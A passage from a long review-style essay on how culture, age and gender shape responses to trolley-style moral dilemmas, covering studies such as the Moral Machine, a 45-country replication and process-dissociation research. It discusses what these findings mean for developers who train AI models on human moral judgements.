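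| Cluster | Drop in rating due to force | Bayes factor | Extra drop due to force when the plan needs the victim | Bayes factor | People in second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 190 | −0.11 | 0.6 | 323 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 24 million | 1.00 | 9.4 | 690 |
| Western | 0.59 | 80 | 1.23 | 150 billion | 2,971 |

Personal force lowered acceptability in every cluster, in both the trolley and speedboat versions. Its interaction with intention was clear only in the Western cluster, but it may exist in the others too. Bago and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,800 people per cluster to detect it, and exclusions left the Eastern and Southern clusters far short. In the trolley version, the evidence for the interaction became very strong in the Southern cluster when they put back participants who knew the dilemmas, and in the Eastern cluster when they excluded no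 one. The speedboat results remained inconclusive in both clusters throughout. The researchers suspect that some participants struggled to follow the speedboat story, which Greene's team had written for Americans.

Bago and colleagues call the effect of personal force culturally universal, but caution that they can speak only for the cultures they tested. The supplement to *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* lists all 45 countries, and again none is in Africa. Their sample is skewed differently from the Moral Machine's, with about two-thirds women and an average age of 26. Since participants resist the push both in a sample of mostly young men and in one of mostly young women, the imbalance between the sexes probably doesn't explain the result. We can learn little about older people from either sample.

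### Why the two studies explain national differences differently

Bago and colleagues expected collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, to strengthen the interaction between force and intention. They reasoned that guilt and shame make people reluctant to push, and that people in collectivist cultures feel these emotions more often. Their planned tests were inconclusive. In an additional analysis, they found no evidence that people in more collectivist countries rated sacrifice as less acceptable overall.

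Awad and colleagues asked which countries accept sacrifice more. Bago and colleagues mainly asked whether culture changes the effect of particular features of a dilemma, and they did not measure relational mobility. Awad and colleagues' result on relational mobility could therefore be right even if collectivism explains nothing.

The measure of collectivism was also poorly suited to comparing East and West. It gives a country's distance from the United States, which scores 0. According to the supplement, Britain and China both score 0.075 and Brazil scores higher, so the measure cannot explain a difference between Britain and China. The national samples also differed in age and gender, which could hide or mimic an effect of culture. American participants had an average age of 21 and were 23% male, while Japanese participants had an average age of 44 and were 64% male.

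Bago and colleagues did find a clear link between individuals' attitudes to competition and their judgements. People who agreed with statements such as "Winning is everything" and "Competition is the law of nature" considered sacrifice more acceptable. The researchers call this trait vertical individualism. It varies among people within every country, so a national average for individualism could miss its influence.

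Finally, Awad and colleagues asked what the man in blue should do, while Bago and colleagues asked whether an action was morally acceptable and told participants that the question was not about what anyone would actually do. Comparisons of British and Chinese respondents suggest that this distinction matters.

### Judging and acting in China, Russia and Britain

*Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas* (Ahlenius and Tännsjö, 2012) has the best national samples, with 3,000 randomly selected respondents in the United States, Russia and China. In Switch, 81% of Americans, 63% of Russians and 52% of Chinese respondents supported diverting the trolley. Jiang and Harvey report a smaller gap in Footbridge, where 39% of Americans and 22% of Chinese respondents supported the push. Because respondents were randomly selected, the differences cannot be explained by the kind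 of self-selection found among volunteers on a website about driverless cars.

The wording, however, could have affected the size of the gap. The English and Russian questionnaires asked whether the person should flip the switch, while the Chinese one asked whether flipping it was morally permissible. Someone can consistently think that an act is permissible and that nobody should do it, so the Chinese wording ought to have attracted more agreement. Jiang and Harvey review experiments that support this. When people judged what someone else should do, the share in favour of acting was about the same as, or lower than, the share who called it permissible. The mismatch may therefore have made the gap look smaller than it is, but measuring the effect would require asking both questions in each language.

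An earlier experiment at an English university, which Jiang and Harvey discuss, tested behaviour with small but real stakes. The researchers had set aside money for meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants watched a ball move across a screen toward photographs of five children, who would lose their meals if it reached them. They had 11 seconds to divert it toward a sixth child, who would lose a meal instead. Of the British participants, 80% diverted the ball, compared with 49% of the Chinese. Among other foreigners who were not native English speakers, 69% did, so living abroad and working in a second language probably do not explain the low Chinese figure.

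In a second experiment, 100 people read scenarios in their own language with no time limit. When five workmen were in the path of a train, 76% of the British and 64% of the Chinese participants said they would pull the lever. This difference was significant after adjustment for age and gender, although the raw gap of 12 points could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. The combined difference over three scenarios was clear. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they considered pulling the lever morally wrong (45% of the British and 36% of the Chinese participants said it was).

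The participants' reasons may explain why people who agree on whether an action is moral can still differ on whether they would take it. Of the 16 Chinese participants who would not pull the lever, five mentioned fate, destiny or nature, and three said they had no right to decide. British participants who refused most often said they did not want the responsibility. Chinese participants also agreed more strongly than British participants that events should run their natural course, although they answered that question after the dilemmas and may have been justifying their earlier answers.

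Jiang and Harvey found a similar pattern in 2025 with 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. The overall difference was not statistically significant. The Chinese participants rated themselves as less likely to act, but gave similar estimates of how many people would find the action acceptable. They were also less inclined than the English participants to sacrifice someone when it meant flipping a switch, but not when it meant pushing someone. Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese people may care more about those who would disapprove. The Chinese group was 13 years younger on average and included more women, so culture was not the only difference between the samples.

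Reluctance to intervene cannot be the whole explanation, because only about half of the Chinese respondents in the random survey called diverting the trolley permissible. The students in England may have been unusual. Still, developers who want to represent Chinese judgements should treat "Is this acceptable?" and "Would you do it?" as different questions.

### Small-scale societies

Nearly everyone in these studies lives in a large society with schools and internet access. *Mayan morality* (Abarbanell and Hauser, 2010) presented moral dilemmas to a Maya farming population in Tseltal, the local language. The participants judged harm worse when it was a means to an end or involved physical contact, as people elsewhere do. But they did not judge causing a death worse than letting one happen, a distinction that Arutyunova and colleagues found in Russia and the English-speaking countries. The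 Psychologist reports that Abarbanell and Hauser thought the villagers' close social ties, and the obligations that come with them, probably explained this result. If a neighbour has a duty to help, failing to help may seem as bad as doing harm.

People who think letting five die is as bad as killing five should be more willing to sacrifice one. This may explain the high acceptance of utilitarian solutions that *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports among small-scale farmers in Nicaragua. Sorokowski, Marczak and Misiak (2020) found the opposite in Papua, Indonesia. In *Trolley Dilemma in Papua. Yali horticulturalists refuse to pull the lever*, they replaced the trolley with a falling tree, which better suits life in a remote valley. The Yali were significantly less willing than Western people to sacrifice one person for five, which is a difference in degree rather than the outright refusal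 the title suggests. Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person*, takes the result as a sign that social and cultural factors shape utilitarian judgements.

The contrast is a problem for the relational mobility hypothesis. People in close-knit villages presumably have few chances to replace their neighbours, so the hypothesis predicts low acceptance in both places. The studies used different stories and may have asked different questions, so the contrast does not refute the hypothesis. But two farming societies can differ as much as an Eastern and a Western country, so "small-scale society", like "the East", is too broad to treat as a single category.

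Other researchers have studied intention in the ordinary sense of whether someone did harm deliberately or by accident. In 2016, Barrett and colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones, one urban and one rural. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* quotes their finding of substantial variation in how much intentions mattered, but criticises their method. According to ProSocial World's *Are large scale societies outliers*, people generally judged deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm, and the difference was especially large among urban Americans and smallest among rural Fijians.

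People who give intention little weight in an experiment may still understand it. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They expect catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community must repair the damage. But the same people readily consider intention when they discuss wrongs, including incest. Astuti and Bloch conclude that these people are thinking about both who is to blame and what incest would mean for society as a whole. A questionnaire with one scale for "how bad" would merge the two.

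Moral judgements also depend on what people were thinking about just beforehand. Villagers from Yasawa, in Fiji, judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. After researchers asked them to think about people's thoughts rather than actions, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere sometimes judge others only by their actions and the results. Cultures may therefore differ in when they set intention aside, and a handful of test stories would not show this reliably.

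### How language can pass for culture

Jiang and Harvey note that people give more utilitarian responses to trolley dilemmas when they answer in a second language. A common explanation is that a foreign language stirs weaker emotions, so pushing someone feels less terrible. Suppose half the people in each of two countries would accept pushing someone when asked in their own language, and using English raises acceptance by 10 percentage points. A researcher who questions one group in its own language and the other in English will get 50% and 60%, which will look like a cultural difference even though there is none.

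Bago and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding the 6.7% of participants who were not native speakers of the survey's language. To check each translation, a second group translated it back into the original language, and the translators discussed any discrepancies. Two people from outside academia then read the result, and the local laboratories suggested changes to suit their participants. Even so, 19% of Eastern participants found the material confusing, compared with 9% of Western ones. Removing confused people makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also changes whom they represent.

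Awad and colleagues were less able to control for language. They checked their translations by back-translation, but the site's ten languages did not include the main language of more than a dozen of the 42 countries, including Poland, the Netherlands and Turkey. If answering in a second language raises acceptance, the figures for these countries may be too high.

In Asia, acceptance tended to be lower where the site was available in the main local language. The four least accepting places were South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China, and the site had versions in Korean, Japanese and Chinese. The four most accepting were Vietnam, Israel, Turkey and India, and it had no version in Vietnamese, Hebrew, Turkish or Hindi. The match is imperfect because many Indians could use the English version and some Israelis the Arabic one, so language probably does not explain all of the variation within Asia.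 Researchers could test how much it explains by randomly assigning bilingual people in one country to answer in one language or the other.

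## Comparisons of age groups and of men and women

Most respondents in the cross-national studies were in their twenties or early thirties, so their answers are weak evidence of how people judge at 14 or at 70. Researchers who compare age groups directly usually find that older adults give fewer utilitarian responses to sacrificial dilemmas than younger adults do. In most comparisons, women also give fewer than men. The causes are less certain. An older person might refuse to push someone off a bridge because they are more averse to killing, have trouble keeping track of the story, or grew up in the 1950s. A developer who wants a model to represent older people's values would want to record the aversion to killing but not the trouble following the story.

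### Older adults accept fewer sacrifices

McNair, Okan and colleagues (2019) recruited 152 Americans aged 18 to 25 and 150 aged 55 to 81 for *Age differences in moral judgment*, using Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone read 26 sacrificial dilemmas, including two trolley cases. In another, a lion approaches an open gate with three visitors in front of it, and the head zookeeper can save them only by pushing a colleague against the gate, where the lion will kill him. After each dilemma, participants said whether they would carry out the act and rated how morally acceptable it was. They also rated how pleasant or unpleasant, and how calm or agitated, they had felt while deciding.

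On average, the younger group would have acted in 14.3 of the 26 dilemmas (55%) and the older group in 10.4 (40%). The older group also rated the acts as less acceptable. The gap did not depend significantly on whether the victim's death was a means or a side effect, or on whether the participant was among the people saved. But individuals within each group varied a great deal. The standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from their group's average, was 6.8 dilemmas in the younger group and 8.2 in the older one. The gap of 3.9 dilemmas between the groups' averages is about half the standard deviation within either group.

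The older participants reported more unpleasant feelings about the dilemmas. McNair and colleagues had considered the opposite possible, because other research suggests that older people tend to experience less negative emotion. Using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third, they attributed about 0.8 dilemmas, or a fifth of the gap, to unpleasant feelings. This assumes that the feelings came before the answers, but participants rated their feelings only after answering, so people who had refused to act may have described feelings that suited their refusal.

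A second experiment, with 136 older and 150 younger participants, used four of the deadly dilemmas and four in which the victim would suffer milder harm, such as embarrassment or losing a rucksack. The older group again would have acted less often (in 1.9 of the four deadly dilemmas, against 2.4), but the two groups' acceptability ratings did not differ significantly. As in the comparisons of British and Chinese respondents, groups that roughly agreed on how acceptable an act was still differed in how willing they were to do it. The researchers chose the deadly dilemmas that had shown the largest age gaps in the first experiment, so the size of the gap is not typical of sacrificial dilemmas.

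Older participants in this experiment also agreed more with statements such as "one should never harm an innocent person", which accounted for a further part of the gap. The evidence for the role of feelings was weaker than before, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when McNair and colleagues removed 42 people who had failed an attention check.

Other researchers have found similar gaps, but not in every kind of dilemma. Huang, Faul and colleagues (2021) compared 117 adults with an average age of 22 and 82 with an average age of 68. The older group gave more deontological responses only when the deontological choice was the immediately compelling one. The gap may also appear well before old age. *Moral decision-making during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Daley, Cunningham and Kensinger, 2022) describes an experiment on allocating scarce ventilators in which middle-aged and older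 adults both gave fewer utilitarian responses than younger adults.

### Process dissociation

None of these results shows whether older people mind the harm more or care less about the number of lives saved, since either would lead someone to refuse. Process dissociation estimates the two tendencies separately. Conway, in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, describes the theory behind it, that emotional reactions to harm drive deontological judgments and reasoning about outcomes drives utilitarian ones. If the two processes are independent, a person can be strong in both or weak in both.

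The method needs two versions of each dilemma. In one, the harm saves more lives than it costs. In the other, the same harm brings no net benefit, as it would if pushing the large person off the footbridge only stopped the boxcar from crushing five parked bicycles. Researchers count how often a person or group rejects the harm in each version and calculate two numbers:

U = share rejecting harm with no net benefit − share rejecting harm that saves more lives

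D = share rejecting harm that saves more lives ÷ (1 − U)

U measures how far answers depend on outcomes, and D measures the tendency to reject harm whatever the outcome. The formulas come from a simple model. With probability U, a person decides by outcomes, rejecting the pointless harm and accepting the life-saving one. With probability 1 − U, the person ignores outcomes and rejects either harm with probability D. The share rejecting pointless harm is therefore U + (1 − U) × D, and the share rejecting life-saving harm is (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second share from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D.

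Suppose a group of younger adults rejects pointless harm 80% of the time and life-saving harm 50% of the time. U is then 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and D is 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.71. Now suppose older adults reject life-saving harm 65% of the time. The table shows two invented groups of older adults with this rate.

| Group | Rejects pointless harm | Rejects life-saving harm | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
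| Younger adults | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Older adults who reject harm more strongly | 95% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Older adults who follow outcomes less | 74% | 65% | 0.09 | 0.71 |

A researcher who used only ordinary dilemmas would see the same 65% in both older groups and might call both "more deontological". The groups differ in their answers about pointless harm. People who object more strongly to harm reject pointless harm more often than younger adults do, while people who pay less attention to outcomes reject it slightly less often.

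Cho and Gutchess (2025), in *Age-related Differences in Moral Decision-making*, used this method to compare 65 adults aged 18 to 22 with 63 aged 60 and over. Under traditional scoring, the older adults were more deontological, as in earlier research. Process dissociation showed that they had a lower U, while D did not differ between the groups, a pattern like the last row of the table. Differences in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, statistically accounted for the gap in U. Cho and Gutchess suggest that declining working memory makes it harder to weigh an act's harms and benefits.

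If this explanation is right, some of older people's deontological responses do not reflect a principle. Someone who loses track of the details and answers at random will reject harm half the time in both versions, which gives a U of 0 and a D of 0.5. A developer who trained a model on such answers would teach it older people's difficulty with the test. Simpler stories, or letting people reread them, might narrow the gap.

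If older adults react more negatively to the harm, as McNair and colleagues suggest, they should have a higher D. But Cho and Gutchess's groups were too small to rule this out. With about 64 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which was roughly the size of McNair and colleagues' age gap. Cho and Gutchess would probably have missed a difference a fifth as large. McNair and colleagues did not measure working memory. Their older and younger participants did equally well on a short test of numerical reasoning, but the test was so hard that 80% of participants could not answer more than half of it.

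Evidence from younger adults does not clearly support the memory explanation. If limited working memory makes people less utilitarian, giving them a second task or hurrying them should have the same effect. Experiments that used these and similar methods to interfere with people's thinking, covering about 14,000 people, had a pooled effect in the expected direction, but it was not statistically significant.

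Older people also differ from younger ones on questions that require no calculation. In *The Consequentialist Scale*, Kosteletos, Zioga and colleagues (2023) asked 415 Greek speakers aged 18 to 67 how far they agreed with ten general statements, five about keeping to rules and five about maximising happiness. The group that scored higher on rules than on happiness consisted mainly of older people. Working memory is unlikely to explain why someone agrees that some rules should never be broken. However, the scores may not be fully comparable across ages. Among people aged 36 or under, the answers fell into the two intended sets, but among older people the answers to the happiness statements split into two separate sets.

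### Growing older or being born earlier

All these researchers compared people of different ages at about the same time. Anyone who was 65 in 2018 was also born around 1953, so the comparison cannot show whether people's judgements change as they age or whether people born earlier have always judged differently (a cohort effect).

*Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?* (Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman, 2018) reports three studies. In the first, older respondents gave fewer utilitarian responses than younger ones. In the second, a panel judged several dilemmas twice, eight years apart, and their answers showed no overall change. In the third, a recent sample accepted sacrifice more than an earlier sample of the same age had. The researchers conclude that younger generations increasingly favour the utilitarian response.

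To see how far the results support this, let *a* be the effect on acceptance of growing a year older, *b* the effect of being born a year later, and *t* the effect of a year of social change, which everyone experiences at the same time.

| Comparison | Effect measured, per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different ages, same date | *a* − *b* | Lower acceptance among older people |
| Same people, eight years later | *a* + *t* | No overall change |
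| Same age, later date | *b* + *t* | Higher acceptance in the later sample |

All three results follow if *a* and *t* are both zero and *b* is positive, which is the cohort explanation. They also follow if *b* is zero, *a* is negative and *t* is equally large and positive. Ageing would then make people less accepting of sacrifice while social change made everyone more accepting, and the two effects would have cancelled out over the eight years. The third study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because *b* + *t* is the second row minus the first. The cohort explanation is more plausible because it does not require two opposite effects to be equal, but it is still an inference.

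Researchers could learn more by following people born in several decades over the same years, including some into their seventies. If working memory matters, acceptance should fall among people who pass 60 or 70 during the study and stay steady among those who go from 30 to 45. A single panel's average could hide this pattern, particularly if younger members became more accepting as older ones became less so. Even this design could not distinguish an ageing effect that was equally strong at every age from a change in society, because both would shift all the groups together.

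The same problem affects the explanations for the age gap. McNair and colleagues suggest that moral idealism, meaning agreement with principles such as never harming the innocent, grows stronger with age. But the study they cite compared adults averaging 56 years old with teenagers averaging 19, so the difference could equally be between generations.

The Irish Times' *Would you kill one person to save five?* overstates the evidence for the cohort claim. It cites 61% acceptance of the push in the United States, a figure from the 42-country trolley study, as a sign of how far opinion has shifted. A single survey cannot show a shift, and most of this one's respondents were young men.

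How long a dataset stays useful to a developer depends on whether ageing or birth cohort causes the difference. If ageing causes it, answers from people in their sixties today should still be a reasonable guide to people in their sixties in 2050. If birth cohort causes it, today's 30-year-olds will keep their more utilitarian judgements as they age, and answers from today's older people will represent fewer and fewer living people.

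### Children and adolescents

Even very young children distinguish between the switch and the push. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* (Bacchini, De Angelis and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that used Lego models to present the cases to three-year-olds. Among the children, 87% favoured acting in Switch and 27% in Footbridge, compared with 91% and 31% of adults.

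It is less clear how acceptance changes between childhood and adulthood. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision-Making* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a large difference in China between 84 pupils aged 12 to 16 and 99 students aged 18 to 26. The adolescents tended to act more often in both Switch and Footbridge. In Switch, 77% of them would have pulled the lever, compared with 45% of the young adults. The adolescents are the unusual group, since the adults' figure is not far from the 52% of randomly selected Chinese respondents who called pulling the lever permissible.

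Participants then discussed each case in groups of three friends of the same age and gender, and had to agree on an answer. Adolescents mostly kept to their individual choices in Switch. Among adults, support for pulling the lever fell to 35%, although this change alone could have been due to chance. Groups that refused to act gave reasons such as the legal trouble they would face, the five workers' own responsibility for being on the track, and everyone's equal right to life. Adolescents who refused considered their refusal less moral than adults who refused considered theirs.

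Jiang and colleagues offer several explanations for adolescents' greater acceptance. Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist who proposed stages of moral development, thought younger people focus on outcomes and only later give weight to law and conscience. In another theory, adolescents attend to exact numbers while adults respond to the general meaning of a situation. School may also teach children to put the majority's good first. The experiment did not test these explanations against one another. All the adolescents came from a single school, so local teaching could account for part of the result.

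Other comparisons gave conflicting results for adolescents. Jiang and colleagues describe one in which children aged 9 and 10 and adolescents aged 13 and 14 were, as groups, more utilitarian than adult women. When researchers repeated it with an adult group made up equally of men and women, only the children still differed from the adults. The first result for adolescents may therefore have come partly from comparing teenagers of both sexes with women, who tend to accept sacrifice less than men do.

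Results within adolescence conflict too. Bacchini and colleagues asked 755 Italian pupils in the second or fifth year of secondary school whether the act was morally acceptable. The younger pupils accepted both the switch and the push more often. But an earlier comparison of ninth and twelfth graders, cited by Bacchini and colleagues, found no difference in how often the two groups gave utilitarian responses. The older pupils were better at justifying their answers.

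Hao and Liu (2016), in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, tested 204 people in Beijing: children aged 8 to 10, adolescents aged 13 to 15, undergraduates, and adults aged 60 to 70. The frequency of deontological responses followed a curve with more than one bend across the four groups. In this study too, children and adolescents accepted sacrifice more than the undergraduates did. The curve therefore probably resembles an inverted U, with deontological responses most common in early adulthood and less common again by the sixties.

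That would contradict the American findings on older adults. But the Beijing groups differed in schooling as well as age. The younger adults were all at university, while only about a fifth of the older ones had attended one. The two generations had also grown up in very different periods of Chinese history. Hao and Liu's results therefore cannot show whether the same people would become more deontological in their twenties and less so forty years later.

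They do cast doubt on the idea that a single mental skill explains the changes. Hao and Liu also tested how well people understood the beliefs and intentions behind remarks such as white lies and irony. Better understanding went with fewer deontological responses among children, adolescents and older adults, but with more among the undergraduates.

### Men and women

The best evidence on gender comes from *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015), which reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants in total. It reports gaps as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. On ordinary scoring, men preferred the utilitarian response more than women did (*d* = 0.52). Process dissociation showed that most of this gap came from deontological inclination (D), which was stronger among women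 (*d* = 0.57). Utilitarian inclination (U) was only slightly stronger among men (*d* = 0.10).

If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.57 means that a randomly chosen woman has a higher D than a randomly chosen man about 66% of the time. For U, the man scores higher 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if men and women did not differ.

Women and older adults both give fewer utilitarian responses, but apparently for different reasons. Women resemble the invented group in the process dissociation table that rejects harm more strongly, whereas the older adults in Cho and Gutchess's study resemble the group that follows outcomes less. Training a model to be "more deontological" in general would not properly represent either difference.

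Friesdorf and colleagues attribute the gap between men and women to emotional reactions to harm rather than to reasoning about outcomes. According to PsyPost's *Gender difference in moral judgments rooted in emotion not reasoning study finds*, Friesdorf considers the result evidence against the stereotype that women are less rational because they are more emotional. The small difference in U supports her view. The evidence for the role of emotion is less direct, because D is calculated from answers and does not measure feelings. Some support comes from Conway and Gawronski, who found in 2013 that the deontological tendency is associated with concern for others' suffering, according to a later article, *Gender Difference in Responses to Moral Dilemmas* (2025). Their research also linked this tendency to religiosity, which need not involve a stronger emotional reaction to a particular victim.

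A high D can also reflect a dislike of getting involved. In process dissociation, both versions of a dilemma ask about performing a harmful act, so a person who dislikes getting involved will reject both. Part of the gap between men and women could therefore be a difference in willingness to act. Gawronski and Ng's four-version dilemmas avoid this problem. The 20 questions in the reanalysis covered lying and abortion as well as killing and torture, so the figures do not describe life-or-death dilemmas alone.

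The gap between men and women seems to depend on what researchers ask. Among the Italian adolescents, boys accepted the push more often than girls did, but Bacchini and colleagues report no such difference for the switch. This would fit a gap that comes mainly from a reaction to harming someone directly. Among the Greek speakers who rated general principles, Kosteletos and colleagues found no significant effect of gender, so men and women may hold similar principles and still respond differently to a described killing.

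A gap of this size can distort comparisons between countries. In the 45-country replication, the Japanese sample had a far larger share of men than the American one. If the gap between men and women were half a standard deviation in both countries, this imbalance alone would make the Japanese sample about a fifth of a standard deviation more accepting of sacrifice.

### Culture, gender and age in one analysis

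Arutyunova and colleagues examined all three characteristics together. They analysed the answers of 327 Russian respondents and 332 from Western countries, mostly the United States, Britain and Canada. All had volunteered on a website, rated 30 sacrificial dilemmas from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), and passed two attention checks. The researchers averaged each person's 30 ratings into one score.

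| Sample | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 3.98 | 3.72 |
| Western | 4.44 | 3.89 |

All four averages are within half a point of 4, which means "permissible". Culture, gender and age group each had a statistically significant effect. To see how much they explain together, take each respondent's distance from the overall average, square it and add up the results. The total is 840.59. A model that includes culture, gender, five age groups and every combination of them accounts for 100.96 of this:

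100.96 ÷ 840.59 = 0.12

The remaining 88% is variation among people of the same culture, gender and age group. The 12% is slightly too high, because a statistical model with so many combinations of these groups fits some of the chance variation in the sample. The standard correction reduces it to about 9%. Knowing a respondent's culture, gender and age group would reduce the typical error in predicting that person's score by only 5% or 6%, compared with guessing the overall average every time. Telling a language model to answer as a Russian woman in her fifties gives it only this kind of information.

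Western men and Russian women are the furthest apart of the groups in the table. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Western man would still be more accepting than a randomly chosen Russian woman only about 68% of the time. Similarly, no characteristic of the respondents reversed a preference on the Moral Machine.

Careless answering cannot explain much of the variation within groups, because people who were more accepting in some of the 30 dilemmas tended to be more accepting in the rest. On a standard measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, the Russian sample scored 0.93 and the Western sample 0.96. Some of the variation may come from how people use the scale, since a person who likes high numbers will choose them throughout. But much of it is probably real disagreement between people whom a developer might treat as interchangeable.

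Arutyunova and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that culture affected men's judgements but not women's. They based it on finding a statistically significant difference between Western and Russian men but not between Western and Russian women. To show that culture matters more for men, they would need to show that the two differences differ from each other, and their model's test of this was not significant (p = 0.14). The gap between the cultures was 0.46 points among men and 0.17 among women, so culture may still matter more for men, but confirming this would require a larger sample.

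In the Russian sample, older participants were clearly less accepting, with a correlation of −0.23 between age and acceptance. In the Western sample the correlation was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, although a test for a steady decline across the five age groups did detect one. It is uncertain whether age matters more in Russia. A direct comparison of the two correlations suggests that it does (p is about 0.01), but in the full model the effect of age group did not differ significantly between the cultures. An earlier web study that Arutyunova and colleagues cite found that age explained just 1.4% of the variation in trolley judgements.

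In both samples, older respondents chose "forbidden" more often, while the use of "obligatory" did not change with age. A growing objection to harm would explain this better than a declining ability to compare one death with five, because that decline should also make "obligatory" less common. But few of these respondents were old enough to have serious memory decline, so the result does not contradict Cho and Gutchess.

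Most of the decline among Russians occurred early. Average acceptance was 0.52 points lower among those aged 25 to 34 than among teenagers, and only another 0.27 points lower among those aged 45 to 69. The teenagers differed significantly from every group over 25, but those groups did not differ significantly from one another. This pattern fits the studies in which adolescents accept sacrifice more readily than adults. It also means that comparing people under 26 with people over 55, as McNair and colleagues did, could make a change that happens mostly in the twenties look like an effect of old age.

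The oldest Russian group had only 27 people. Because individuals varied so much, the margin of error on that group's average is about ±0.4 points, which is larger than the difference between its average and that of Russians in their thirties. A developer therefore could not use these data to give a model separate judgements for the two groups.

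## Whether the answers are stable and match behaviour

People of the same culture, gender and age disagree widely about dilemmas. Some of that variation would appear even if researchers asked one person the same question twice. Datasets of moral judgements usually record each person's answer to a question only once, so a developer who trains a model on them assumes that people would answer the same way next week. A developer who wants the model to do what people would do also assumes that people act in line with their answers.

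### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to judge the same acts in sacrificial dilemmas three times, with six to eight days between sessions. Across six dilemmas rated on a seven-point scale, an average of 49% of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma between the first two sessions, typically by about two points. Many of these changes were only of degree, but 14% of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale, moving by 3.6 points on average. The correlation between ratings in the two sessions averaged 0.66.

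Answers probably change between sessions not just because philosophers designed the dilemmas to be difficult, since other questionnaires about morality had similar correlations between sessions. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) tested three explanations for the changes and, according to the researchers' summary, found no evidence for any of them. The researchers leave open that some of the changes are measurement error, which would include misread questions and careless clicks. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) had already found that the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds for reasons.

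### Ten sessions of choosing between kidney patients

Surveys meant to inform AI systems more often ask people to choose between two options, as the Moral Machine did. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether such choices are stable by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, for up to ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks.

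In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. The researchers meant three of these pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion, and they shuffled the layout to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They measured stability as the share of times a participant made their most common choice for a pair. Someone who flipped a coin each of the 20 times a pair appeared would score about 59% on average.

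Stability was at least 99% for the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for the divisive ones. In the smaller study, only one pair really divided participants, and its stability was 90%. People departed from their usual choice about 10% to 14% of the time on divisive pairs. The article's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, but its tables do not support this. Only five of the 52 people analysed in the larger study answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

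If a researcher presents a dilemma twice, someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give two different answers 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), even though they depart from their usual choice only 14% of the time. The average rate of differing answers across participants was closer to a fifth, because some participants were much more stable than others.

The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the decision was for that participant. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each participant's choices how much weight they gave to each feature, then used these weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. The closer two patients' scores were, the less stable the choice between them (the gap and stability had a correlation of 0.43). Haste does not explain the changes, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. The number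 of features to compare does not explain them either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the divisive pairs did.

This is awkward for developers because close decisions are the most informative. An easy choice may confirm that someone values extra years of life, but only a hard one shows how many of those years they would give up to help a patient with two dependents. Some of the people who changed their answers may have been indifferent, like the British respondents who would toss a coin between patients of nearly the same age. If a survey forces indifferent people to choose, they will look inconsistent.

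Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the researchers trained each same-person model on one session but used all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, and models trained on less data are noisier. Even models trained on simulated answers that always followed a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time.

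### Instability and group averages

Random changes in people's answers pull a group's average toward 50%. Suppose that 80% of people in one country and 60% in another lean toward the same option, and that everyone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time. The survey results would be

0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 72%

0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 57%

and a real gap of 20 points would appear as a gap of about 14. If all groups are equally changeable, instability therefore hides part of the difference between them and cannot create one.

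However, if people in one group change their answers more often than people in another, that alone can create a difference between the groups. Suppose 80% of people in each of two countries lean toward an option, but they depart from their usual choice 5% of the time in one country and 20% of the time in the other. The option would then get 77% of answers in the first country and 68% in the second. The same problem can affect comparisons of age groups if, as Cho and Gutchess suggest, declining working memory affects older adults' answers. Boerstler and colleagues' sample was small and mostly American, so it provides little evidence on whether stability differs between groups.

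Other changes are systematic, so a larger sample will not remove them. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 people in which the act people judged more moral could depend on how the researchers asked, even when the methods of asking should have been equivalent.

### Five mice and an electric shock

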